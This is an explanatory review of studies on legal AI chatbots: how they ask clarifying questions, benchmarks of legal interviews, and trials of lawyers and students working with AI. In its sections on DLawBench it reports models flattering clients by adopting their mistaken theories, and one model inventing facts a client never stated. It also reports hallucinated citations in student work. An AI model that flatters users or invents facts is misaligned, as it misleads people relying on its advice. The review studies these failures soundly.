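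The system first searches legal texts for facts that bear on each possible answer and links them in a network. It then tracks the degree of belief in each answer. Unlike an ordinary probability, this belief can be assigned to a group of answers when the evidence doesn't distinguish between them. In the tenant's case, half of the belief might go to "the landlord is late" and the other half to "late or not late." The system splits the undecided half evenly, which gives "late" a score of 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. It answers only when one option reaches 0.85, so here it would ask the question that it estimates will reduce uncertainty most. If no option reaches 0.85 within 15 turns, the system gives no answer.

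With GPT-5 nano, a small model, this method found the right option in 66.5% of cases, after 5.9 turns on average. When the same model simply decided at each turn whether to ask or answer, it was right in 17.1% of cases, after 2.6 turns. Picking one of the four options at random would be right about 25% of the time. Missing facts can't explain a score below that, so something else must have lowered the simpler version's score, and the comparison probably overstates the benefit of careful questioning.

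The advantage also depends on the model. An earlier method that plans its questions a few steps ahead scored 32.8% with GPT-5 nano but 60.8% with the larger Qwen3 32B, close to the new system's 64.3%. The main results of *InfoGatherer* compare only methods that ask questions. Without a run that asks no questions and one that supplies the full exam item, they can't show how much asking improves accuracy or how much of the gap between those two conditions it closes.

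When the researchers replaced the retrieved legal texts with reference text that the model wrote itself, accuracy with GPT-5 nano fell only from 66.5% to 64.1%, but the system needed 8.2 turns instead of 5.9. For a tenant who may give up after a few questions, the extra turns could matter more than the lost accuracy.

### Facts that a client can't supply

The complete conversations in LexPilot are based on the facts the court found, which no client has at the start of a dispute. *Legal Fact Prediction* (Liu, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this matters, using 657 Chinese civil cases (the match with LexPilot's 657 claims is a coincidence). Models predicted the court's decision on each claim, either from the evidence the two sides had submitted or from the facts the judge eventually established. The study involved no clients and no clarifying questions.

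GPT-4o predicted 50.7% of the outcomes correctly from the evidence and 55.8% from the facts the judge established. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 50.8% to 56.4%. Today's models would surely do better on both than these 2024 models, but the small gain is still informative. The judge's findings raised accuracy by less than six percentage points, and both models got more than four in ten outcomes wrong even with them.

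Established facts helped less when the defendant had also submitted evidence. In those cases, the average accuracy of the four general-purpose models rose by 2.3 percentage points, compared with 5.9 points when only the plaintiff's side had evidence. In one contested case, the parties disagreed about when a restaurant tenant had moved out. The tenant produced a closure notice and chat messages giving May 31, while the landlord said the tenant was still there on July 7. The judge accepted the landlord's date, and the tenant owed rent for June. A chatbot that had asked this tenant for the move-out date would have been told May 31, perhaps sincerely, and would have based its advice on a date the court later rejected.

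Our tenant could face the same problem if her landlord denies receiving the June 20 letter. The useful follow-up question is then whether she can prove she sent it. Clarifying questions therefore need to cover what evidence the user has as well as what happened.

Liu and colleagues also had the model first write out the facts the judge was likely to find, then predict the outcome from those facts and the evidence. For the general-purpose models, this closed 38.5% of the gap between predicting from evidence and predicting from established facts. LexPilot uses a different scale, so this figure can't be compared directly with the 40% that Claude Opus 5 recovered by asking questions. But it shows that a model can sometimes predict better by organizing the information it already has, without asking the client for more.

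The order of the evidence also affected some models. In cases with evidence from both sides, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that the plaintiff would lose outright 1.8% of the time when the plaintiff's evidence came last and 18.4% of the time when the defendant's came last. Plaintiffs actually lost outright in 17.2% of these cases. GPT-4o's predictions of outright defeat barely changed with the order. If newer models still have this weakness, questioning the client could make it worse, because the client's answers come at the end of the conversation and give only the client's side.

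### What changes when real people take part

In LexPilot and *InfoGatherer*, a model plays the client and is given the key facts. A real client might lose letters, feel embarrassed about unpaid rent or abandon the conversation after the second question. A good result therefore shows that the system would benefit if a person could supply the right facts, but whether people do so remains untested in these studies.

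*Intelligent Legal Assistant* tests a system that asks users for missing facts, asks where they live, and looks up the relevant laws. In a blind comparison with GPT-4o and two commercial legal products, AI Lawyer and Callidus AI, 100 real users rated the system's accuracy 4.8 out of 5. They gave GPT-4o 3.2 and the higher-rated commercial product 3.8, and 90% said they would prefer to use the paper's system.

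But the "accuracy" ratings are users' own impressions. Nobody compared the advice with a correct legal answer, and users like our tenant can't easily judge whether it is right. The system also differs from its rivals in ways other than its questions. Asking for the user's location may by itself prevent many errors, and the structured answers may look more professional. The ratings are good evidence that people like this kind of consultation, but not that it gives them more accurate advice.

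*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also gives a reason to distrust such ratings. It describes an experiment with 180 people on everyday choices such as buying earbuds or finding an apartment. Half answered two clarifying questions before an AI assistant gave its recommendation, and the other half got a recommendation straight away. Each participant completed three tasks, and in two of them the recommendation broke a requirement stated in the task. For example, the task might require a lock to be installed within a week, and the assistant might recommend an installer who couldn't come in time.

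Participants who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the recommendations and more often accepted them unchanged, including the faulty ones. Their recommendations reflected their stated preferences, so the questions may not be the only cause of these differences. People were not very good at finding these errors to begin with. In a pilot with 21 participants, six noticed a broken requirement and one noticed a false statement of fact.

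In this experiment, participants who had answered questions were more likely to accept a mistake in a part of the recommendation that the questions had covered than a mistake elsewhere. If the same is true of legal advice, a tenant who has just told the chatbot about June 20 may be especially unlikely to notice that its answer still counts from May 31. However, none of the tasks involved law, and people might check legal advice more carefully than a recommendation for earbuds.

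## Whether systems ask the right questions and clients can answer them

In the pilot study by Zhang and colleagues, each student described 50 cases after looking at each one for two minutes. Each case depended on two key details. Students without legal training conveyed 68% of these details, and law students conveyed 87%.

Of the 400 messages from students without legal training, 176 (44%) lacked at least one of the two details that could change the answer, and 79 lacked both. Of the 400 messages from law students, 83 (21%) lacked at least one, about half the rate.

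Our tenant might do better or worse than these students. She lived through the events and has the letters, so she may remember more than someone who read about them for two minutes. But the students worked from a court's account, which had already picked out the relevant facts, and unlike them, she may be embarrassed about her unpaid rent.

### What models do about a missing fact

Three models from the first half of 2026 rarely pointed out what was missing from such messages. Zhang and colleagues give a full breakdown of what the models did instead.

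| What the reply did | GPT-5.4 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated that the account lacked a necessary fact | 7.3% | 5.8% | 4.2% |
| Explained how the answer depends on the missing fact | 31.7% | 34.7% | 27.4% |
| Gave general advice that ignored the gap | 19.7% | 25.1% | 32.0% |
| Predicted the outcome anyway | 41.3% | 34.4% | 36.3% |

The low figures for stating that a fact was missing somewhat understate how well the models did, because explaining how the answer depends on the missing fact is also a reasonable way to handle it. In one example, a worker wanted 4,380 yuan in unpaid wages from a boss who insisted that a foreman had done the hiring. The reply explained what would follow if the boss was the employer and what would follow if the foreman was. That may have been more useful than a question, because the worker might not have known the answer. He had signed some kind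 of agreement but couldn't remember what it said.

A chatbot could likewise tell our tenant that the landlord is late only if she gave him her new address in writing more than 30 days ago. She could then work out that he still has time. Conditional answers get harder as more facts are missing, because each missing yes-or-no fact doubles the number of possible answers, so three produce eight. She also has to recognize which answer applies to her. Even if every conditional reply counts as a success, about 60% of the replies from GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 and 68% of those from Kimi K2.5 failed to deal with the missing fact.

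Newer models did much better in LexPilot's main test, which instructed them to check whether the facts were sufficient and to ask a question if they weren't. The models saw both a complete and an incomplete account of every case. In a separate test, they always had to ask about the incomplete accounts. They had two attempts and succeeded if at least one question concerned the disputed point and the client could answer it from the facts of the case.

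| Model | Recognized an incomplete account | Recognized a complete account | Asked a useful question when required to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 61% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 61% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80% | 62% | 69% |
| GLM-5.3 | 78% | 53% | 69% |
| LegalOne-8B | 77% | 59% | 62% |
| Kimi K3 | 73% | 55% | 66% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 72% | 48% | 68% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 72% | 55% | 61% |
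| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71% | 53% | 66% |
| LawLLM-7B | 32% | 53% | 39% |

Zhang and colleagues rank the models by macro-F1 on how well they recognize whether an account is complete or incomplete. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two groups. Each F1 score is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP is the number of accounts the model correctly put in the group, FP the number it wrongly put there, and FN the number it wrongly left out. Claude Opus 5 came first with 0.721. Flipping a coin would score about 0.5, and asking a question every time would score 0.333.

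The separate percentages are more informative because one mistake is usually more harmful than the other. Treating an incomplete account as complete can lead to wrong advice, which is usually worse than the extra question a client gets when a model treats a complete account as incomplete. Claude Opus 5 treated 39% of the complete accounts as incomplete. Some of its questions may have been sensible, since a careful lawyer might still want to see the lease even when an account contains everything the court relied on.

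Recognizing a gap and finding the right question seem to be partly separate skills. LegalOne-8B, a small model specialized in Chinese law, had a higher macro-F1 than all five general-purpose open models but asked a useful question less often than four of them. If the two skills were independent, Claude Opus 5 would both recognize the gap and find a useful question in about 62% of cases (0.84 × 0.74). The skills probably overlap, because a model that overlooks an issue is also unlikely to ask about it, and that would push the figure toward 74%. Even then, about a quarter of clients with incomplete accounts would not be asked a useful question. This helps explain why questions recovered only part of the gain from complete facts in the prediction test.

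The three models from US companies were best at asking about who owned something or who was at fault, and worst at asking about amounts of money. An amount often depends on several payments that the client mentions at different points, so no single gap is obvious. If our tenant's landlord returned part of the deposit and billed her for two repairs, a model would probably be worse at asking her the right questions.

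### Interviews that need more than one fact

One useful question is enough to pass LexPilot's test, but many consultations need a longer interview. *LeCoDe* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) is based on 3,696 real consultations that Chinese lawyers gave on short-video platforms. Annotators with legal training listed the key facts in each conversation, about nine on average, and rated their importance from one to three. In the test, a simulated client opens with the real client's first question and holds the remaining facts. The model can question the client for up to ten rounds before it gives advice.

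GPT-4 obtained 35.9% of the key facts and Qwen-max 39.8%. Both models are old, and today's would probably obtain more, but their failures are still instructive. GPT-4 stopped after an average of 4.9 rounds, although it was allowed ten. Qwen-max used all ten and gained only four percentage points more, so persistence alone didn't help much. The models also didn't concentrate on the most important facts. When Yuan and colleagues gave those facts more weight, GPT-4's score rose only to 37.2%.

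Training made a larger difference. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, obtained 31.1% of the facts before extra training and 37.2% after training on what the real lawyers had said. It obtained 53.8% after the researchers trained it on questions that a stronger model had written to target each key fact. Another version, trained on questions that covered up to three facts at once, obtained 51.0% in 6.6 rounds instead of 9.2.

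Models that gathered more facts did not always give better advice. DeepSeek-R1 obtained only 27.6% of the key facts, yet its advice received the highest overall rating of any model. Another language model rated the advice by comparing it with a summary of the real lawyer's recommendations. Experts mostly agreed with this kind of rating, but it also favored fluency and completeness, so a polished answer could score well despite a poor interview.

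*LeCoDe* also offers some evidence that real clients can answer questions. They spoke at least as much as the lawyers did and supplied many of the facts only when a lawyer asked. However, the annotators could list as key facts only those that came up in the conversation, so a date the client didn't know or the details of a lost contract would be missing from the list. The benchmark therefore can't show how often a good question goes unanswered.

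Some legal procedures require a complete account of the facts; a Polish tax authority, for example, can't issue a ruling until the taxpayer has provided one. *Factual State Discovery Benchmark* (Bystroński, Tagowski et al., 2026) tests whether a language model can draw out every relevant fact through dialogue. This goal is more demanding than asking one good question about the main point in dispute, and it suits any task in which the decision-maker will rely on the written account without talking to the client.

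### From the client's story to a legal analysis

Clients also get things wrong. *DLawBench*, published in June 2026, tests whether a model can find the facts when the client's account is mistaken. It uses 461 court cases, 264 under Chinese law and 197 from US federal courts. For each case, legal experts wrote an average of 12 pairs of entries setting out what the client believes and what the court found. The simulated client is given only the client's version. In about two-thirds of the pairs, the court corrected, narrowed or rejected that version.

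In one case, a factory worker named Huang accepted 4,000 yuan for an injury and later believed the settlement was invalid because the factory had pressured him into it. The appeal court instead set it aside as grossly unfair. Huang had signed on the day he left the hospital, before anyone had assessed his disability, and for far less than the law provided. He also didn't know that the factory had applied the day before to have the injury recognized as work-related. A lawyer who asked only about the pressure would have argued a weaker case and might never have learned the dates that helped show the settlement was unfair.

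The model interviews the client for up to ten turns and then writes a legal memo. Three other language models score the interview and the memo against lists written by the experts. A scoring model is excluded when its developer also made the model that wrote the memo. Legal experts agreed with the scoring models on 95.5% of the 422 items they checked.

| Measure | What it assesses | In the tenant's case | GPT-5.5 |
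|---|---|---|---|
| Fact coverage | Whether the model collected the facts | The memo mentions the June 20 letter | 0.837 |
| Inquiry | Whether it asked the questions and made the checks on the experts' list | It asked for a copy of the letter | 0.576 |
| Fact resolution | Whether the memo corrects the client's version where the court did | The memo drops her claim that the landlord is late | 0.583 |
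| Issue resolution | Whether the memo deals with the legal points on the experts' list | It explains when the 30 days start | 0.541 |
| Fidelity | Whether the interview supports the memo's statements | It doesn't invent a reply from the landlord | 0.934 |

GPT-5.5 came first among 26 models. It scored 0.837 for collecting facts but 0.562 for legal reasoning, which is the average of fact resolution and issue resolution, so collecting facts isn't enough. It correctly handled roughly 70% of the facts it collected (0.583 ÷ 0.837). If better interviewing had let it collect every fact, and it had handled the additional ones equally well, its fact resolution score would have risen only from 0.583 to about 0.70.

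Other models had a wider gap between coverage and legal reasoning. Grok 4.1 Fast collected almost as many facts as GPT-5.5, with a coverage of 0.805, but scored 0.349 for legal reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 collected fewer, with a coverage of 0.730, and scored 0.440. LegalOne-8B had been fairly good at recognizing incomplete accounts in LexPilot but had the lowest coverage here, 0.202, so noticing that one short account is incomplete is evidently much easier than conducting an interview.

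Among the 26 models, those that gathered information well also tended to reason well, with a correlation of 0.94. Stronger models would probably do both better anyway, so this doesn't prove that better interviews cause better reasoning. A more convincing test would have every model write the memo from the same interview transcript.

The scoring also treats the court's decision as the correct answer, which is harder to justify for some of the American cases. In one, a woman sued a town because the police hadn't enforced a restraining order against her husband. A federal appeals court accepted her theory, but the US Supreme Court rejected it. A model that defended her theory would lose points for adopting the client's mistaken view, although a competent lawyer might have made the same argument before the Supreme Court ruled. Decisions this prominent are also likely to be in the models' training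 data, so some models may have memorized the outcome.

All 26 models date from before June 2026, and current ones would probably score higher. LexPilot tests more recent models on a simpler task, so its results aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.6 Sol still failed to ask a useful question in about a quarter of cases there.

### When the model adopts the client's theory

Sycophancy is harder to see in a consultation than in a casual chat, because the model can choose questions and legal rules that fit the client's theory without ever saying the client is right. *DLawBench* illustrates this with an employee who claimed that part of a year-end bonus was missing. The employee believed the employer had calculated the bonus for an accountant instead of a deputy finance manager, and pointed to a salary figure on a pay slip.

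Claude Opus 4.6, acting as the lawyer in this test, asked about the employment contract, the rules on performance pay, changes of position and the relationship between two affiliated companies. It collected 95% of the facts, and the interview supported everything in its memo, giving it a fidelity score of 1.000. But it scored only 0.100 for fact resolution and zero for issue resolution.

The memo treated the dispute as one about unpaid wages and an unauthorized change of position. It cited the pay slip as strong evidence that the employer had acknowledged the debt, and discussed time limits and how to preserve evidence. It should first have addressed whether any contract or policy entitled the employee to the bonus, and whether the job title determined its size. Without an entitlement, the time limits didn't matter. The memo also needed to establish which of the two companies was the employer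 at the time.

A supervisor would have trouble catching this mistake by checking the memo against the transcript, because the two agreed. She would have to know employment law well enough to see that the memo had skipped the first question. Expert review helps most with this kind of error, but only if the reviewer works through the problem herself instead of confirming that each statement has a source.

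Questions can also favor the client's theory. For our tenant, "Do you have proof that the landlord missed the deadline?" assumes that he missed it, while "When did the deadline start?" does not. One form of sycophancy listed in *DLawBench* is asking questions that complete the client's theory without testing it.

It is less clear that sycophancy caused the mistake in the bonus case. *DLawBench* treats high fact coverage with low fact resolution as a sign of sycophancy, but a model that misunderstood the law on bonuses would produce the same pattern. To tell these causes apart, researchers could give the model the same facts from the employer's side, or from a client who doubts the claim. If its conclusion favored the client's view each time, sycophancy would be the better explanation. The bonus case is also an example the researchers chose, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

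### Clients who say little

*DLawBench* ran every case with four kinds of client. The cooperative client answers readily. The dependent client defers to the lawyer and is unsure what matters. The withdrawn client gives short, reluctant answers, and the adversarial client challenges the lawyer. The facts of a case are the same for all four clients, so differences in the scores come from how the client talks.

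Models gathered less information and reasoned less well with dependent and withdrawn clients than with cooperative ones. Adversarial clients caused less trouble. This makes sense if the main difficulty is getting information, because clients who argue usually reveal something. A withdrawn Huang would say that he signed on the day he left the hospital and that the boss paid some of the bills, but he wouldn't mention the sequence of dates unless the lawyer asked about particular documents.

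In a second example, a model assumed answers that the client had not given. The client complained that an online post about suspected child abuse had violated a child's privacy and reputation. The client avoided saying whether the photo hid the child's face, whether the post gave a real name, and whether the authorities had confirmed the abuse. Kimi K2.6 stopped asking questions after eight of its ten turns. Its memo then described a recognizable photo and a real name and treated the abuse report as fabricated. It scored zero for both fact resolution and issue resolution.

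The turn limit didn't cause this, because the model had two turns left. It could also have written that the facts were unknown and explained why they mattered. A reviewer is more likely to catch this than the error in the bonus case, because she can compare the memo with the transcript and see that the client never said these things. The fidelity score, which roughly measures how well the memo matches the transcript, was 0.777.

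Dependent and withdrawn clients may be common among the people advice services exist to help, including victims of abuse and people ashamed of a debt. If so, a chatbot tested only with cooperative clients will perform better in tests than in use.

### How answering questions affects the client

A client can correct the system twice, first by supplying a missing fact and then by noticing that the answer is wrong. Supplying the fact may make people less likely to notice the error. The experiment by Zheng and colleagues described earlier found this effect, but it tested everyday choices, not legal tasks.

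| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Satisfaction, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The questions made people more willing to accept the recommendations that followed, whether correct or faulty. Acceptance rose by 15 percentage points for correct recommendations and 13 for faulty ones, so the questions did not noticeably weaken people's ability to tell them apart.

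Whether that does harm depends on how much the questions improve the answers. Suppose a chatbot that asks no questions gets 40 answers in 100 wrong, and people accept 39% of the wrong ones, or about 16. If people accept 52% of wrong answers after answering questions, the chatbot has to reduce its errors to 30 just to keep the number of accepted mistakes the same. At these rates, questions have to remove more than a quarter of the errors before users accept fewer wrong answers. LexPilot's kappa scores don't measure errors in this way, so they can't show whether questions reduce current models' errors by that much.

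Among people who had answered questions, the acceptance rate was 60% when the mistake was in a subject the questions had covered and 43% when it was elsewhere. The 43% is close to the 39% among people who hadn't answered any questions. People may regard a subject as settled once they have discussed it, or a recommendation may look right to them because it visibly follows their own answer. Zheng and colleagues couldn't separate these explanations, because the recommendations in their experiment always followed the answers.

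Suspicion rarely led to a correction. After the experiment, the researchers explained each mistake and asked whether the participant had noticed it. People who only suspected that something was wrong left the faulty part unchanged 90% of the time, almost as often as people who noticed nothing (92%). Those who recalled noticing the specific mistake left it unchanged 24% of the time. Participants may have overstated what they noticed when recalling it, but the results suggest that a vague warning to double-check an answer would achieve little.

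A more specific prompt might work better. Zheng and colleagues suggest asking users to compare the result with their requirements, and having the system apply extra checks to the parts its questions covered, but the experiment tested neither idea. Our tenant's chatbot could show her the date it counted the 30 days from and ask whether that was the day she gave the landlord her address. Participants' ratings of trust didn't differ significantly between the two groups, so a service that only surveys its users about trust could miss the change in how they check.

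### What happens with real users

No published trial appears to have measured whether members of the public reach more accurate legal conclusions with a chatbot than without one. The closest evidence comes from medicine. In *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Effective Human Interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,298 people to work through medical scenarios with one of three language models or with whatever source they would normally use. The models working alone identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. Tests with simulated patients did not predict this failure, which is a concern for legal research because LexPilot, *LeCoDe* and *DLawBench* all depend on simulated users. The percentages themselves don't carry over to law, because the models, including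 GPT-4o, are now old and a tenant can look up the date of a letter more easily than a patient can describe a pain. A legal trial could follow the same design by giving people a deposit dispute, letting some of them use a chatbot, and checking whether they then know what the landlord owes and when.

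## Whether a lawyer working with AI is more accurate than either alone

In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, members of the public did far worse with a language model than the model did on its own. Lawyers might do better, because they can recognize a good answer and check its sources. The fullest legal test is *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), which measured the accuracy of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together on the same cases. The team was clearly more accurate than the person alone, but hardly more accurate than the AI alone.

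### Debt cases reviewed three ways

When a company sues someone over a debt and gets no response, it can ask the court for a default judgment, which may let it take money from the person's wages. Fewer than 9% of defendants in California debt collection cases respond, so court staff are often the only people who check the company's paperwork, and they have a few minutes per case. The researchers audited 100 cases in which a California court had granted a default judgment. In 37, the court should have made the company correct errors first. In four, it should have reduced the amount, and in another four it should have refused judgment, for example because the debt was too old.

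The researchers built an assistant that checks seven legal requirements in each case file, which is about 55 pages long. For each requirement, a search program finds the relevant pages, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 copies the relevant passages from them. Other software looks for those passages in the original file and discards any it can't find. GPT-4.1 then uses the remaining passages to recommend "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and gives reasons, with links to the highlighted passages.

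The researchers recruited 66 law students, trained them for 80 minutes and gave each of them 12 cases, with up to ten minutes for each case. One group saw the AI assistant's recommendations and the other worked from the files alone. Three research assistants checked every case separately, and the researchers treated the majority view as the correct answer because they didn't trust the court's own rushed decisions.

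Students with the assistant were 4.9 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster, taking about 36 seconds per requirement instead of 49. Both differences were statistically significant. The researchers also scored the assistant's recommendations with no student involved.

| Requirement | What the file must show | Person alone | AI alone | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date | When the debtor last paid, and that the company sued within four years | 78% | 86% | 88% |
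| Charge-off balance | The amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | The debtor's name and last known address | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Chain of title | Every company that has owned the debt since the write-off | 87% | 92% | 92% |
| Agreement to the debt | A contract or a statement showing use of the account | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | A statement signed under penalty of perjury | 96% | 98% | 99% |
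| Consistency | That the company asks for no more than it did in its complaint | 90% | 93% | 90% |
| Average | | 88.3% | 92.6% | 93.1% |

The team matched or beat the AI on six of the seven requirements and did worse on consistency. On average, the AI alone was 4.3 points more accurate than the students alone, and the team was 4.9 points more accurate, so the students added about half a point to the AI's accuracy. Each group's results cover 217 case reviews, or 1,519 separate decisions, and the team got roughly ten more of these right than the AI did.

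Worledge and colleagues read the comparison more favorably. They divide the team's gain over the person by the AI's gain over the person, so a figure above 1 means the team beat the AI. This ratio can make small differences look more impressive than they are. The highest figure, 2.33, is for agreement to the debt, where the team was only three points better than the person and the AI was one point better.

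The researchers tested whether the team differed significantly from the students alone, but report no such test against the AI alone. A rough calculation that treats every decision as independent gives a margin of error of nearly two percentage points either way, much larger than the half-point difference. Comparing the team and the AI case by case might be a more sensitive test. For now, the study is good evidence that the students didn't make the AI's decisions worse overall, but weak evidence that they improved them.

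### Which mistakes the assistant prevented

An accuracy score gives equal weight to two different kinds of mistake. Missing a defect may let a company collect money it has no right to, while faulting a valid file causes delay and extra paperwork. The published rates allow a rough estimate of how many mistakes of each kind the students made.

Each group's reviews contained 105 defects. Students alone found about 81 of them, and students with the assistant found about 87. But the students with the assistant found slightly fewer on two requirements, catching 16 of 24 faulty addresses instead of 18 and 13 of 17 faulty balances instead of 14. Differences of one or two cases may well be chance, but automation bias could also cause them if the assistant approved a bad address and the student didn't check it.

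Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The team made about 74 more correct decisions than the students alone, and in about 68 of these the assistant had helped a student not to reject a valid file. The result is harder to apply to a real court because the students tended to reject too much, whereas the court had rejected none of 100 requests on these grounds, although six contained major defects. Court staff would need help to stop accepting defective requests. Worledge and colleagues suggest that the assistant might uncover more additional defects in court than it did with such suspicious students, which is plausible but untested.

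Students were about 90% accurate on the consistency requirement with or without the assistant, but that score hides a large difference in their errors. Students with the assistant found 18 of the 19 defects, compared with 11 for students alone. They also wrongly faulted about 20 valid files instead of 14, which nearly cancelled out the gain in accuracy. A court that cares most about wrongful judgments might still greatly prefer the result with the assistant. Worledge and colleagues don't report how many defects the assistant found on its own, so how much the students contributed to finding them is unknown.

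The task also suits a human checker unusually well, because finding a payment date in 55 pages takes time but confirming a highlighted one takes seconds. Reviewers saved the most time on requirements that involved searching many pages for a particular fact. In our tenant's case, an adviser could quickly confirm the date on the June 20 letter if the system displayed it, but highlighting wouldn't help her if the letter wasn't in the file.

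Court staff know the work better than the students did, but they may have only four minutes per case. They would also use the assistant for months, long enough to start trusting it too much or ignoring it. The researchers plan to study its use at the court for a year before it becomes permanent.

### Trials without an AI-alone condition

In most experiments on AI and legal work, every condition includes a person, so they can't show what the person adds.

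The most cited study, *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), tested two tools. Vincent AI retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them. OpenAI's o1-preview was an early reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. According to *New Research from Michigan Law Professors Supports Real-World Value of AI* (Needham, 2025), each of 127 law students completed six tasks, such as writing a client email or analyzing a complaint, two with each tool and two without AI. The researchers randomly assigned which tool, if any, each student used for each task, then graded the work for accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism.

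LawNext (2025) reports the working paper's results. Needham adds that students using Vincent AI produced about as many hallucinations, such as invented cases, as students without AI.

| | No AI | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality gain, on the tasks that improved | – | 8% to 15% | 10% to 28% |
| Time saved, on five of the six tasks | – | 14% to 37% | 12% to 28% |
| Hallucinations in the finished work | About the same as with Vincent AI | 3 | 11 |

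Quality improved on four of the six tasks, though not on drafting a confidentiality agreement. Much of the gain was in clarity, organization and professionalism. With o1-preview, students also produced deeper analysis on three tasks. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, and the only clear improvement came with o1-preview on a task that required students to focus on a single document. A memo can therefore get a much better grade without being more reliable about the law.

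The hallucinations are few for the amount of work, since each condition produced 254 assignments if every student finished. The 11 with o1-preview still matter because students submitted them after having the chance to check them. Without the model's unedited answers, it is impossible to know how many others the students removed.

An earlier trial, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), found less benefit. Students given GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly and inconsistently. The separate exam study by Choi and Schwarcz also scored the model alone, and with the best prompts GPT-4 scored higher than the average student who used it. The two legal studies that tested the person alone, the AI alone and both together disagree about whether adding a person makes the AI less accurate. They may disagree because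 the default-judgment assistant showed the exact page, while an exam answer gave the student little to check against.

Daniel Schwarcz, who worked on all three of these student studies, prefers to compare lawyers with and without AI. That comparison suits a law firm that is deciding whether to buy the tool and will have a lawyer sign the work either way. A tenants' advice service with one housing specialist and 300 waiting clients instead needs to know which drafts her review would improve.

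### When to bring in the AI

The order of the work may matter as much as the tool. Nicholas Bednar, David Cleveland, Allan Erbsen and Schwarcz tested this at the University of Minnesota in the fall of 2025, with about 100 second- and third-year law students using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The students worked on restrictions on goods that bind later owners. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, describes the study's four stages.

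| Stage | Time limit | Who used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize the law from five sources | 75 minutes | Half the students |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without the sources | 10 minutes | Nobody |
| Write a memo applying the law to a client's facts | 60 minutes | Nobody |
| Revise the memo | 20 minutes | Everybody |

In the first stage, the students with AI uploaded the sources and asked Gemini for the rule. They then had instructions to read the sources, check the answer and ask follow-up questions. Their summaries were 50% to 70% better than the other students', according to Minnesota Law Magazine.

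These students wrote better memos in the third stage, although the researchers had predicted that they would fall behind once they lost the AI because they had done less of the thinking themselves. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Schwarcz explains that the advantage disappears once the analysis controls for the quality of each student's summary. He concludes that AI helped the students understand the law, and that they kept this understanding afterwards.

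Another possible explanation is that students could consult their own summaries while writing the memo, so those who had used AI also had better notes. On the multiple-choice questions, which tested understanding without notes, the researchers report only that using AI had not reduced comprehension. Better notes are still useful to a lawyer, but they would not help her much when a judge asks an unexpected question.

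A reader commenting on Leiter Reports' *Does AI degrade human comprehension and reasoning?* (2026) objected that 75 minutes was too short to absorb the material unaided. One of the study's authors replied that the sources came to 12 pages and that students without AI took 69 minutes on average, which the author takes as a sign that they had enough time. But an average so close to the limit suggests that many students used nearly all of it. The gap between students with and without AI might have been smaller if they had been given a whole afternoon.

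In the last stage, when everyone revised with AI, the weaker memos improved but the stronger ones got worse. Schwarcz guesses that tired students with 20 minutes left accepted too many of the AI's changes. He says AI can make a careful sentence ambiguous by subtly changing its wording, and writers easily miss this in their own work because they know what they meant.

Some of this pattern would appear even if the AI had no effect. Grading is inexact, so the memos with the highest first grades include some that were graded too generously, and their second versions will tend to score lower. The lowest grades will tend to rise for the same reason. The experiment had no group that revised without AI, so we can't tell how much of the decline the tool caused. Schwarcz also says that o1-preview and Vincent AI helped strong students as well as weak ones in the earlier trial, so any harm may be specific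 to hurried revision.

The form of AI assistance can also matter. In *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2024), 206 law students found information in legal complaints and judged the complaints' quality. When AI highlighted passages, the students finished about 30% faster, with no measurable loss of quality. A one-sentence AI summary made no difference, and adding it to the highlighting reduced the time saved. Highlighting directs readers to the original words, much as the default-judgment assistant did, while a summary adds more text to read and verify.

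### AI tools against lawyers without AI

The Vals AI legal research test of July 2025 compared AI with practicing lawyers but did not test lawyers working with AI. Three AI legal research tools and ChatGPT scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. Accuracy counts for 50% of the overall score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and presentation for 10%. On accuracy alone, the AI tools averaged 80% and the lawyers 71%, according to Scott in *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds*.

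The lawyers came from a US firm and had experience in legal research. They had two weeks to answer and could use the usual legal databases and any other resource except generative AI. Other lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. This was a reasonable test of lawyers working without generative AI, although Vals AI notes that the lawyers wrote shorter answers and may have lost points for leaving out elements the graders expected.

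Other features of the test probably favored the AI tools. Nobody could ask a follow-up question, and Mondaq points out that most questions seem to have had a single direct answer. Companies could also withdraw their products before publication, which they would have had little reason to do if their scores were good. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private.

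The lawyers did better than the AI tools on four of the ten types of question. Vals AI says they had an advantage on questions that required more context, a comparison of several jurisdictions or a judgment about how to combine sources. That suggests a lawyer could improve some of the AI's answers, at least if she knew which ones to change.

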